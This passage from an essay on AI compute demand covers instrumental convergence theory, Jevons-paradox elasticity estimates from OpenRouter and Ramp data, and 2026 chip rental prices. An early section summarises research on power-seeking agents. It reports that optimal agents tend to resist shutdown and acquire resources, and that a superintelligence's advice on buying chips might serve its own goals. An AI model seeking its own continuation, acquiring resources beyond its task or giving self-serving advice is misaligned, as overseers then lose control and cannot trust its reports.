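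In the longer run, Bostrom expects resources to become very easy for a technologically mature superintelligence to acquire. It could launch one self-reproducing probe and let the probe's descendants gather material from other star systems. Expanding might then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. In the model, p would fall towards zero, and an agent would keep acquiring compute as long as more of it had any value.

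### Whether most goals lead to more compute

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to express these arguments mathematically. In their model, an agent acts on a world divided into regions and cares about the state of some regions but not others. They prove that every optimal plan involves taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if the agent can get more resources out of that region than it puts in and needs them to achieve a better result elsewhere.

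The paper's toy example is a world made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it destroys all of the bits there, or all but one, provided that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. With fewer 0s to change, the agent would run out of uses for the energy and could leave some of the region alone.

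The model also leaves out the main reason an AI would want chips, which is to think. Its agent always finds the best plan without needing compute to do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave it to future research to show when an agent with limited reasoning ability would seek more computing power.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes a more general approach. It models a world as a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. It defines the agent's power in a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3.

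The proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose going left leads to one final state, and going right leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the left-hand state's reward with that of one of the right-hand states makes right the best choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and some that favour right have no such partner. By similar reasoning, under most reward functions, an agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, at least if it cares about its average reward over the long run.

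The results from Turner and colleagues are good evidence that keeping options open is useful for many goals, but weaker evidence about demand for chips. The proofs cover only perfect agents in finite worlds, and the idea that such agents would accumulate resources is a conjecture. The paper's measure of power also rises more and more slowly as options are added. An agent with a free choice among n states gets n ÷ (n + 1) on average, so the second option adds about 0.17 and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. An agent that had to use resources to get each option would soon stop adding them.

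The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more critical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. He says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Likewise, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources first would delay the milk.

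Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs people. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. In the model above, p includes the price of a chip and anything else the agent gives up to get it, which depends on the agent's goals as well as its intelligence.

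He then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as acquiring chips or not acquiring them. In a series of decisions, however, he finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, if an agent is offered a different prize each day until it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day, because the best of the later prizes is likely to be better than the first.

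Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to further choices and refusing to play ends the game, his random agent is more likely to play. Compute may be a special case, though. A chip matters mainly for what an agent can do later, so the results about series of decisions apply, and an agent that runs on chips will usually have more options if it has more chips. That is a reason to expect many agents to want spare compute, but not to expect them to want an unlimited amount.

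Random desires also describe commercial AI poorly, because companies train their systems to do particular jobs. Gallow raises this point but sets it aside. If training works as intended, the goals that developers choose will matter more than what is true of most possible goals.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent that wants a vast amount of computation might still do very little of it now. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that this could explain why we see no sign of aliens. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

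By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Reversible computers would erase fewer bits, but would still have to erase some to correct errors. So a civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible would gather its resources, shut down almost everything, and wait for the universe to cool.

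Such a civilisation would need to be extraordinarily patient. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it could slow down or pause its minds so that the wait felt like no time. It would also have to stop its own members from using the energy early and defend its territory against others.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the physics of this hypothesis in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and they argue that it doesn't have to go into the background radiation. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, whatever the temperature of space. The universe is full of objects that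 are out of equilibrium with each other, so a civilisation has no reason to wait for space to cool before using them.

Waiting would pay only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. For a warm body with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, in space at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues calculate that the number of bits it could erase is

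N = C ÷ (k × ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a body at 300 kelvin, waiting for space to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.3 would raise N about tenfold. A civilisation that let the body cool along with space, using each small temperature difference as it appeared, would gain almost nothing from the wait.

Bennett and colleagues have the better argument about when to compute, since they allow for resources that the original paper left out. But neither side expects such a civilisation to want fewer resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to expand before it goes dormant, and Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling of space gives it an extra reason to control as much matter as it can.

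Waiting can also make sense over a few years. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and a computation that can't change software midway would take three years with today's version. An agent that waited a year could do it in one year with the new version, finishing a year earlier than if it had started immediately. A patient agent might therefore put off buying chips while software was improving quickly, though rivals would make this risky. Omohundro expects agents to acquire resources early, both to use them for longer and to keep others from getting them first.

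### When a company owns the system

AI systems now work for companies, which own or rent the chips and decide what to do with any savings. Google, for example, kept the capacity that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered, and AlphaEvolve had no use for it. In such cases, V is the value of the work to the company, and p is what the company pays for compute. Google planned to spend more even as its models became cheaper to run, so it evidently still had valuable uses for more compute.

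Today's agents don't necessarily use all the compute they are allowed, even on open-ended tasks. For instance, the research agents that the Princeton team tested left much of their budget unused.

If an owner lets an agent choose how many copies to run and how long they think, the amount of compute it uses depends on how the owner trained it. Training that rewards good results and ignores the compute used to get them in effect treats compute as free, which encourages the agent to use more as long as it helps at all. If training also counts the cost of compute against the result, the agent has a reason to stop. The owner could also ask a superintelligence how many chips to buy, but might find it hard to tell whether the advice served the company's goals or the system's own.

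A company with more chips than it needs can also rent out the extras. They would sit idle only if no one else would pay enough to cover the cost of running them.

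## How buyers have responded to cheaper AI

A company that makes its AI software more efficient can cut its prices, and its customers will then buy more AI work. The company may then need more chips or fewer, depending on how much more they buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

### The elasticity rule

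Let e be the elasticity, and let E be the factor by which software efficiency improves. Suppose that chips cost the same as before and that AI companies pass the whole saving on to their customers. The price of a given piece of AI work then falls to 1/E of its old level. If e is the same at every price, customers buy E^e times as much work. Each piece of work takes 1/E as much compute, so total compute use changes by a factor of

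E^e ÷ E = E^(e−1)

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, compute use rises by 58% if the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1.2, stays the same if it is 1, and falls by 37% if it is 0.8. The Jevons paradox is the case where the elasticity is above 1.

| Elasticity (e) | Compute use after a 10-fold gain | After a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times as much | 0.03 times |
| 0.8 | 0.63 times | 0.25 times |
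| 1 | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

The previous section's model of an AI agent choosing how much compute to use gives the same rule. If the value an agent places on work is proportional to the amount of work raised to the power a, its elasticity is 1/(1−a), which is 2 when a is 1/2. The chess robot that gains the same number of rating points from every doubling of compute has an elasticity of 1, and the translator with one library to finish has an elasticity of 0.

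If prices fall in step with efficiency, total spending on AI work also changes by E^(e−1), because spending is price times quantity. Outsiders can then use spending, which is easier to see, to estimate changes in compute use. If prices fall by less, spending and compute use no longer change by the same factor. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient, but companies cut prices only fivefold and keep the rest as profit. At an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 6.9 times as much work, so spending rises by 38% while compute use falls by 31%.

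The rule also leaves out reasons other than price to buy more AI, such as better models or new customers. If demand at a constant price would have grown G-fold, compute use changes by a factor of G × E^(e−1). With a tenfold gain in efficiency and an elasticity of 0.8, compute use still rises if G is more than about 1.6. So an elasticity below 1 doesn't by itself mean companies will use fewer chips. But an elasticity of exactly 1 with no other growth would be very bad for chipmakers, who would sell only replacements and upgrades.

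### Coal and other energy

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, whose subtitle refers to "the Probable Exhaustion of Our Coal Mines" (Kent Clark Center, *Coal, AI & Jevons*, 2025). He argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people kept finding new uses for cheaper steam power in factories, railways and ships.

Coal is only one case, and it doesn't test the rule cleanly. Britain was industrialising and its population was growing, so it would probably have burned more coal even with the old engines.

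Economists have since studied what happens when cars, homes and factories become more energy-efficient. People use them more, which economists call the rebound, but in most of the cases they have measured, the rebound is smaller than the saving. For a small improvement, the rebound as a share of the saving is e. If a heater becomes 1% more efficient and e is 0.3, its owner uses 0.3% more heat and about 0.7% less energy. People only want their homes to be so warm. Whether AI work is more like home heating or like steam power in 1865 depends on how many uses people have yet to find for it, which the next section discusses.

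### Two scares about chip demand

In January 2025, investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap model would reduce the need for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!", as Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) recounts. (Freedom Bunker is a site that reposts news and commentary.)

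In March 2026, a Google method called TurboQuant set off a similar scare, and this time the shares of memory-chip makers fell. TurboQuant compresses a language model's record of the text it has already processed, which takes up much of a chip's memory when the text is long. SGNL Intelligence's *Jevons Paradox* (2026) argued that month that every such optimisation makes the hardware shortage worse.

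Purchases kept growing after both scares. Alphabet, for example, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 after TurboQuant came out. *There's not enough AI*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying he expects the company to be short of capacity through 2027.

Anyone who sold shares because they expected chip orders to fall soon was wrong. But the fact that orders didn't fall doesn't show that e is above 1. Models were also improving, new customers were arriving, and the leading laboratories were competing with each other, so G may have been large enough to hide a weak response to price. The chip shortage may also have hidden it.

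### Sellers of the same model

The best way to measure e would be to change AI prices at random and see how customers respond, but nobody has published such an experiment. Comparing use across models with different prices is misleading because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens that year.

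Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so OpenRouter often lists the same model from several sellers at different prices. Demirer and colleagues related the number of tokens each seller processed each day to its price, adjusting for its speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepted. Their strictest version also removed lasting differences between sellers and anything that affected demand for a model as a whole on a given day, leaving an estimate of how much more a seller sold when it became cheaper relative to its rivals.

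The strictest version gives an elasticity of 1.11 and a looser one gives 1.08, but without adjusting for model quality the estimate is 0.55. The strictest estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, which is consistent with either a large rise or a large fall in compute use.

These estimates also measure something slightly different from e. When a customer switches to a cheaper seller, that seller's tokens go up but the total doesn't, so the elasticity for a single seller is higher than for the whole market. OpenRouter's software adds to this effect because it can choose a seller automatically and takes price into account.

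Shopot's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a copy of a post by OpenRouter, describes how buyers switched models during a temporary discount on OpenAI's Terra and Luna in August 2026. These models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' models, and the rest came from OpenAI's other models. Because these figures are shares, they can't show how much the discount increased total use.

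The study's short period biases the figure the other way. A firm that sees a lower price today may need months to build a product around it, and day-to-day comparisons miss that delayed demand. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold across the market in the short run, but may over longer periods. That seems right, but companies buy chips to use for years, so chip orders depend on the long-run response, which remains uncertain.

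They also looked at how use changed when new models came out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, cost about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced it almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and it seemed to add to total use without taking much from other models. This is some evidence that cheap models attract new work, but it covers only a few models for 20 days before and after each launch, with no estimate of what would have happened without the launch.

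### Hungrier agents

Buyers can respond to cheaper tokens by doing more jobs or by using more tokens on each job. If prices fell, a firm that answers each complaint with a single request to a model might instead have an agent look up the customer's history, draft several replies and check the best one.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, built a model around this choice. Each firm picks how complex to make its agent, which they call d. A more complex agent does better work, but with diminishing returns, and the number of tokens per job rises steadily:

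tokens per job = 1 + ξ × d

where ξ is a constant. The firm makes its agent more complex until the extra quality is worth no more than the extra tokens. When tokens get cheaper, it chooses a higher d. The total elasticity is therefore the sum of two parts, the response in the number of jobs and the response in tokens per job. If each is 0.6, neither would produce a Jevons paradox by itself, but together they give 1.2.

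Zhang and Zhang then simulated a sudden 50% cut in token prices. The simulated firms gave their agents 45% more reasoning depth, 38% more memory and 25% more use of tools, and the elasticity was 1.42. By the rule above, doubling software efficiency would raise compute use by about a third. But the 1.42 comes from their equations and inputs, so it isn't a measurement of real buyers. The paper is useful for its mechanism, which explains how demand could be elastic even if firms had few new jobs for AI to do.

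There are signs that buyers use more AI as it gets cheaper. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, told Fortune in June 2026 that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents. On OpenRouter, agents probably began using more tokens than people on 6 February 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). By August, agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens a day and people used 1.4 trillion.

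Firms also redesign their agents to save money, which the model barely allows for. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks what its customers spend, offers a tool for managing AI costs. According to Ramp (2026), a third of the businesses using the tool found work they could move to more efficient models. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, says the company is happy for its background coding agent to take 10% longer if that halves the price.

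Agents also don't seem to be working around the clock yet. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, and his colleague Ryan Stevens compared token use by Ramp's customers on different days of the week (*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, 2026). If agents ran without people, each day would account for about a seventh of the total, or 14%. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

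The weekday pattern in AI use suggests that the number of working people and their hours still limit how much AI work firms buy. It isn't strong evidence against agents increasing token use, though. A developer who starts an agent on Tuesday morning and checks its work at lunch may use far more tokens than one who asks a chatbot a question, and all of those tokens count as weekday use.

### OpenRouter's record in 2026

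In November 2026, OpenRouter published a post asking whether the Jevons paradox still held. udn's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the main figures. Since the start of the year, token use had risen 44-fold and spending on tokens 7.6-fold. These figures imply that the average price per token fell by 83%.

Taken at face value, these numbers imply an elasticity of about 2.2 for the whole period. But OpenRouter's own measure fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, and to 1.2 in the part of the fourth quarter that the post covered. OpenRouter said demand was still strong and attributed the drop to buyers learning to use compute more efficiently.

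OpenRouter's measure of elasticity has fallen to 1.2, still slightly above 1, the threshold above which a lower price increases spending. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but 1.2 is a long way from zero, at which people would buy the same number of tokens whatever the price.

All of this assumes that people bought more tokens only because the price fell, which they certainly didn't. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), OpenRouter's head of insights reports that the marketplace handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price per million fell from $0.77 to $0.14. Weekly spending rose roughly 60-fold, from about $385,000 to $23 million, which would imply an elasticity of 3.4 if the lower price were the only cause. But much of that growth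 must have come from new customers, better models and the arrival of agents. Demirer and colleagues report that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed during 2025, so a lower average price can't explain that year's growth.

The high early values of the measure are therefore poor evidence that buyers were very sensitive to price. The later drop doesn't prove that they became less sensitive, because the measure would also fall if new customers arrived more slowly.

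It is unclear which price to use when measuring how buyers respond to cheaper AI. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price paid stayed level in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. In 2026 the best models became more expensive. Tunguz notes that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5.

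The average price per token can also fall because buyers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. Open models handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and about 60% by late September 2026, when they accounted for only 26% of spending. A token from an open model therefore cost, on average, about a quarter as much as one from a closed model. If that ratio had held throughout the period, the shift to open models alone would have lowered the average price by a third.

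OpenRouter's customers, many of them developers and start-ups, may also be unusual among AI buyers. YipitData's *AI & Software* combines OpenRouter's data with data on large companies that buy AI through cloud services, and finds that effective token prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May 2026.

### Flat spending in the autumn

Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American organisations. Their spending on tokens grew about 20-fold between June 2025 and July 2026. It rose by 42% in July, according to Freedom Bunker's account of the data, and then by 1.5% across August and September. In October it rose by 1.65%, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

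Glyman said in November that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke". He suggested that models had become good enough for many jobs, such as accounting, so firms no longer gained much from buying better ones. He also said the change might be temporary.

October's figures fit the description only loosely. If spending rose by 1.65% while the price fell by 21%, the number of tokens rose by about 29%, which implies an elasticity of 1.07, very close to the threshold of 1. Buyers were still responding to lower prices, but by then only enough to keep spending about level.

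Even this may overstate the evidence for the Jevons paradox. Suppose firms would have used 10% more tokens in October at the old price because they were still finding new uses for AI. The lower price would then account for only a 17% increase, and the elasticity would be about 0.67. If efficiency alone had lowered the price, compute use would still have grown, but only because of the new uses.

Monthly data are also too noisy to settle the matter. Freedom Bunker reports that in the week ending 15 November, token use was 27% higher than a month earlier and spending was 12% higher. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 1.9. The two flat months also followed the 42% jump in July, so spending still grew by about 44% over the third quarter.

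Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may partly reflect many engineers being on holiday. It also warns that late transactions can change its estimates. Ramp closely watches the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, because they account for about 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. It first estimated that these firms spent about $7,400 per employee in July, then raised the figure to nearly $8,000. By October the estimate for July was $9,873, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), which is a third higher than the first estimate and a much larger change than those that started the argument.

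There were signs of restraint, though. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in early September. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support's share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Ramp expects such work to rely on cheaper, faster models.

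### From tokens and dollars to chips

The compute needed to process a token varies widely with the size of the model and whether the token comes from a cache. When an agent sends a model the same instructions and documents at every step, the company running the model can reuse its earlier computation on them. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter come from cached prompts.

Suppose a cached token takes a tenth of the compute of a new one, and a customer who used to send 100 new tokens now has an agent that uses 400, of which 85% are cached. The customer's token use has quadrupled, but their compute use has fallen slightly, to the equivalent of 94 new tokens. OpenRouter's 44-fold growth in tokens therefore doesn't imply 44-fold growth in compute, or anything close to it.

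Spending has its own problem, because only part of the money pays for chips:

compute bought = spending × share of it that goes on compute ÷ price of compute

Flat spending on AI means flat compute use only if the share of revenue that AI companies spend on compute and the price of compute stay the same, or if their changes cancel out. If AI companies spent 50% of their revenue on compute instead of 40%, and the price of compute fell by 20%, the same spending on AI would pay for 56% more compute. If the share fell from 50% to 40% and the price rose by 20%, it would pay for a third less.

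The share may well have been rising in the autumn of 2026. Kharazian told IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that spending had slowed while token use kept growing, mostly because competition between the leading AI companies was pushing prices down. When a company cuts prices by accepting less profit, each token still takes the same amount of compute, so compute use rises along with token use. At the extreme, a company can lose money on every customer. On 1 November, Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot, an AI agent sold by SpaceX, was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

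If price cuts come out of profit, they can't continue for as long as efficiency gains can. Companies would eventually have to stop cutting prices or find ways to use less compute, and only using less compute would reduce the number of chips needed to produce each token.

Ramp's and OpenRouter's data also omit much of the demand for compute, including use by most consumers and the chips that AI companies use for research and training. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter of 2026, when spending by Ramp's customers stalled.

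The number of chips a company needs depends on its busiest hours. If employees start most AI work on weekdays, as the Sunday figures suggest, a company needs more chips than it would if the same tokens were processed evenly over the week. It can use the quiet hours for training or for jobs that can wait. Agents that worked through nights and weekends could therefore add many tokens before companies had to buy more chips.

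## How much AI work people could want

Elasticities measured over a few months reflect the uses buyers have already found for AI. Over many years, demand also depends on how much more work AI could do that people would pay for. The history of ordinary computers suggests that people might eventually have all the AI work they want, but a comparison with human labour suggests that they are still far from that point.

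### What happened to spending on computers

Epoch AI makes both comparisons in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, and gives two reasons why better software would raise spending on compute.

The performance effect works through training. With better software, a lab can expect a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a bigger training run becomes a better investment. This only happens if the improvement works at large scale. Epoch AI expects that DeepSeek's changes to V3's design will, but that distillation won't.

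The substitution effect works through the use of finished models. When AI work gets cheaper, buyers spend more on it and less on what it can replace, such as employees. The size of the shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between AI and everything else in the economy. If total spending is fixed and AI's share of it is s, the price elasticity of demand for AI is

e = σ × (1 − s) + s

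When AI's share of all spending, s, is tiny, e is almost equal to σ. If σ is above 1, s rises as the price of AI falls. At σ = 2, e is almost 2 when s is 0.6%, and 1.4 when s is 60%. As s approaches 100%, e approaches 1, because there is hardly any other spending left for AI to replace.

Ordinary computers show that σ can also change. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, according to the economist William Nordhaus, whom Epoch AI cites. Computers grew from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. Then the dot-com boom collapsed, and over the next 25 years the industry shrank as a share of the economy, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that people had enough devices, since a second phone is worth little to someone who can only use one at a time.

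Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that the computation done in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Computation therefore grew by about 26% a year and energy efficiency by about 25%. Demand in a mature AI market could also grow steadily but no faster than efficiency.

### The labour-share ceiling

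Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern because it could do people's jobs. Workers earn about 60% of US output, while spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% of output in early 2025. If AI could do every job and businesses spent their whole wage bill on compute instead, spending on compute could rise 100-fold even if the economy didn't grow.

Hardware spending has probably used up some of that room already. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.6% is about $180 billion. Alphabet alone planned to spend that much in 2026, though partly on buildings and partly outside the US. If hardware's share has since reached 2%, it could rise only another 30-fold. AI companies would also keep some of their revenue. If they spent half of it on compute, the rise from 0.6% would be 50-fold instead of 100-fold.

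A bigger problem is the assumption that AI would earn what labour earned. By Carlsmith's central estimate, running a human mind takes about half an H100. The US has roughly 160 million workers, and a chip can work about four times as many hours a week as a person. If software were as efficient as the brain, 20 million H100s could do all their mental work, and chipmakers had already sold the equivalent of that many worldwide by the end of 2025. To earn the $18 trillion a year that US workers earn, each chip would have to bring in $900,000 a year, while an H100 rents for about $26,000.

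Nobody has software that efficient, many jobs involve physical work, and Carlsmith's estimate could be off by orders of magnitude in either direction. Still, the gap is a serious problem for the ceiling. If there were plenty of chips that could do the work, competition would push down the price of AI work. Spending on compute would then reach the whole wage bill only if people wanted about 35 times as much work as they pay for now.

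If chips were scarce, buyers might bid up the rent on them until AI cost as much as a worker. Spending could then get close to the ceiling, but much of it would go to higher prices instead of more chips. $18 trillion would rent about 700 million H100s at $26,000 a year each, but only 72 million at $250,000.

### What a chip could earn

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and economics, argued in July 2026 that if one H100 could run a human-level AI software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, because human software engineers cost that much. This was about 15 times the spot price, which is the price of renting a chip at short notice.

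Patel noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while the leading laboratories' compute grew about threefold. For both trends to continue, each unit of compute has to bring in over three times as much money every year. A laboratory can use more of its chips to serve customers, but it then has fewer for research. It can also widen its profit margin, which Patel thought was probably already above 80% on Claude Fable. If revenue grew tenfold and compute costs threefold, those costs would fall from 20% of revenue to 6%, and the margin would rise from 80% to 94%. Patel found that hard to believe, so he expected the price of compute to rise instead.

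The price of AI engineers' work would fall as their number grew, because a price depends on the value of the last worker hired, not the average one. The first few might each do work worth $250,000 a year, but the ten-millionth would do something less valuable. If the elasticity of demand for engineering is e, having n times as many engineers multiplies the price of their work by n^(−1/e). With ten times as many engineers and an elasticity of 1.2, the price falls from $250,000 to about $37,000. With thirty times as many, it falls to about $15,000, which is less than an H100 rents for now. At an elasticity of 2, each engineer's work would still be worth about $46,000 with thirty times as many.

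Patel raised this objection himself and answered it by comparing AI workers to skilled immigrants. Economists generally find that skilled immigrants don't lower wages in the long run, because they let people specialise more and their ideas create new work. The mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed is known as the lump of labour fallacy. Patel conceded that AI workers might arrive too quickly and in numbers too large for the comparison to hold.

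A reader who replied to Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that immigrants are also consumers and AI workers aren't. But somebody receives the money that AI workers earn and can spend it, which weakens the objection. A more important difference is how fast the workforce could grow. Immigration usually adds a small percentage to a workforce each year, while a threefold rise in compute could triple the number of AI workers.

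Another reader said Patel had confused value with price. A chip can produce $250,000 worth of software yet rent for far less if enough other chips can do the same job. American engineers' pay also reflects immigration limits and the cost of living in the US, neither of which applies to a chip.

Patel's figure therefore depends on chips staying scarce. He thinks they will stay scarce for some years, because chip production responds slowly to demand, but he expects compute to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. He also acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would rise in price during the 1980s, and lost.

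Even a very large rise in compute rents might not keep AI work expensive for long. Patel predicts that a rise this large would price out low-value uses such as AI-made short videos. A reader answered that the amount of compute needed for work of a fixed quality falls faster than the price of compute is likely to rise. If that amount falls threefold a year, better software would offset a 15-fold rise in rents in about two and a half years.

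### Chip rents in 2026

Rents rose in 2026, though by far less than 15-fold. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that H100 rents had gone up 40% as demand for AI coding tools jumped. Between January and October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. Chipmakers were adding capacity quickly and software was improving, so demand for AI work must have grown faster than the two together could meet at the old rents.

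In late November an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, an H200 $6.88, a B200 $9.52 and a B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the H100 price, Patel's $250,000 was about ten times a year's rent instead of 15. Some of that change may come from how rental prices are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that sellers were advertising H100s in mid-October at a median of $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 for transactions.

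The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it rents for 2.3 times as much. Buyers were evidently paying a great deal for memory, so rents are only a rough guide to the price of arithmetic.

Some chip rental prices then fell. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what its largest customers were paying. SpaceX was also offering 50,000 H200s for about $5 an hour because Anthropic reportedly didn't want to renew its lease on them.

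IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found contract prices for B300s and the related GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that large, well-connected blocks of chips were still getting more expensive and only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 were getting cheaper. His company rents chips to others and was trying to rent more itself. One month of lower prices, after a year in which some rents had doubled, is weak evidence that buyers have as many chips as they want, because new supply would also lower prices.

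### Good enough

Michael Black, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, expects human-level AI to be "good enough" for most real work. People do most jobs now, and their intelligence is limited, so software that takes over those jobs doesn't need to be superhuman. He compares AI to personal computers. In the 1990s, each new generation of programs made existing machines feel slow, and buyers wanted the latest Intel chip. Once ordinary chips could handle browsing, email and video, people felt less need to upgrade.

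Black predicts that demand for training large models will fall and that inference will move to phones and laptops. That would hurt the makers of data-centre chips, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of chips in the world. A phone sits idle for most of the day, so it takes more phones than servers to do the same amount of work.

Glyman explained the flat spending of autumn 2026 in a similar way. He told Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who was interviewing him, that for a job that requires an IQ of 120, progress from 70 to 115 is hugely valuable, but progress from 120 to 150 may be worth nothing. Tan's own explanation, as Freedom Bunker recounts, was that models were improving faster than society could absorb them. If Tan is right, the slowdown should pass as firms learn to use what they have. Ramp itself stopped hiring for a quarter so that its staff would learn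 the tools.

Most firms probably haven't run out of uses for AI, since some spend far more on it than others. According to Ramp, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the typical firm in the top 1% spends about $10,200, over 600 times as much. But the top firms are mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies, and a restaurant or a builder may never have as much for AI to do.

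If buyers did stop wanting smarter models, efficiency gains would reduce compute use much more directly. Unlike OpenRouter's customers in 2025, a firm whose accounting model is good enough has no reason to keep moving to better ones. The compute it needs for each invoice might then fall by two-thirds a year, so it would have to process three times as many invoices each year to keep the same chips busy. Laboratories would also have less reason to train better models, which would weaken the performance effect.

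### Models that can always think longer

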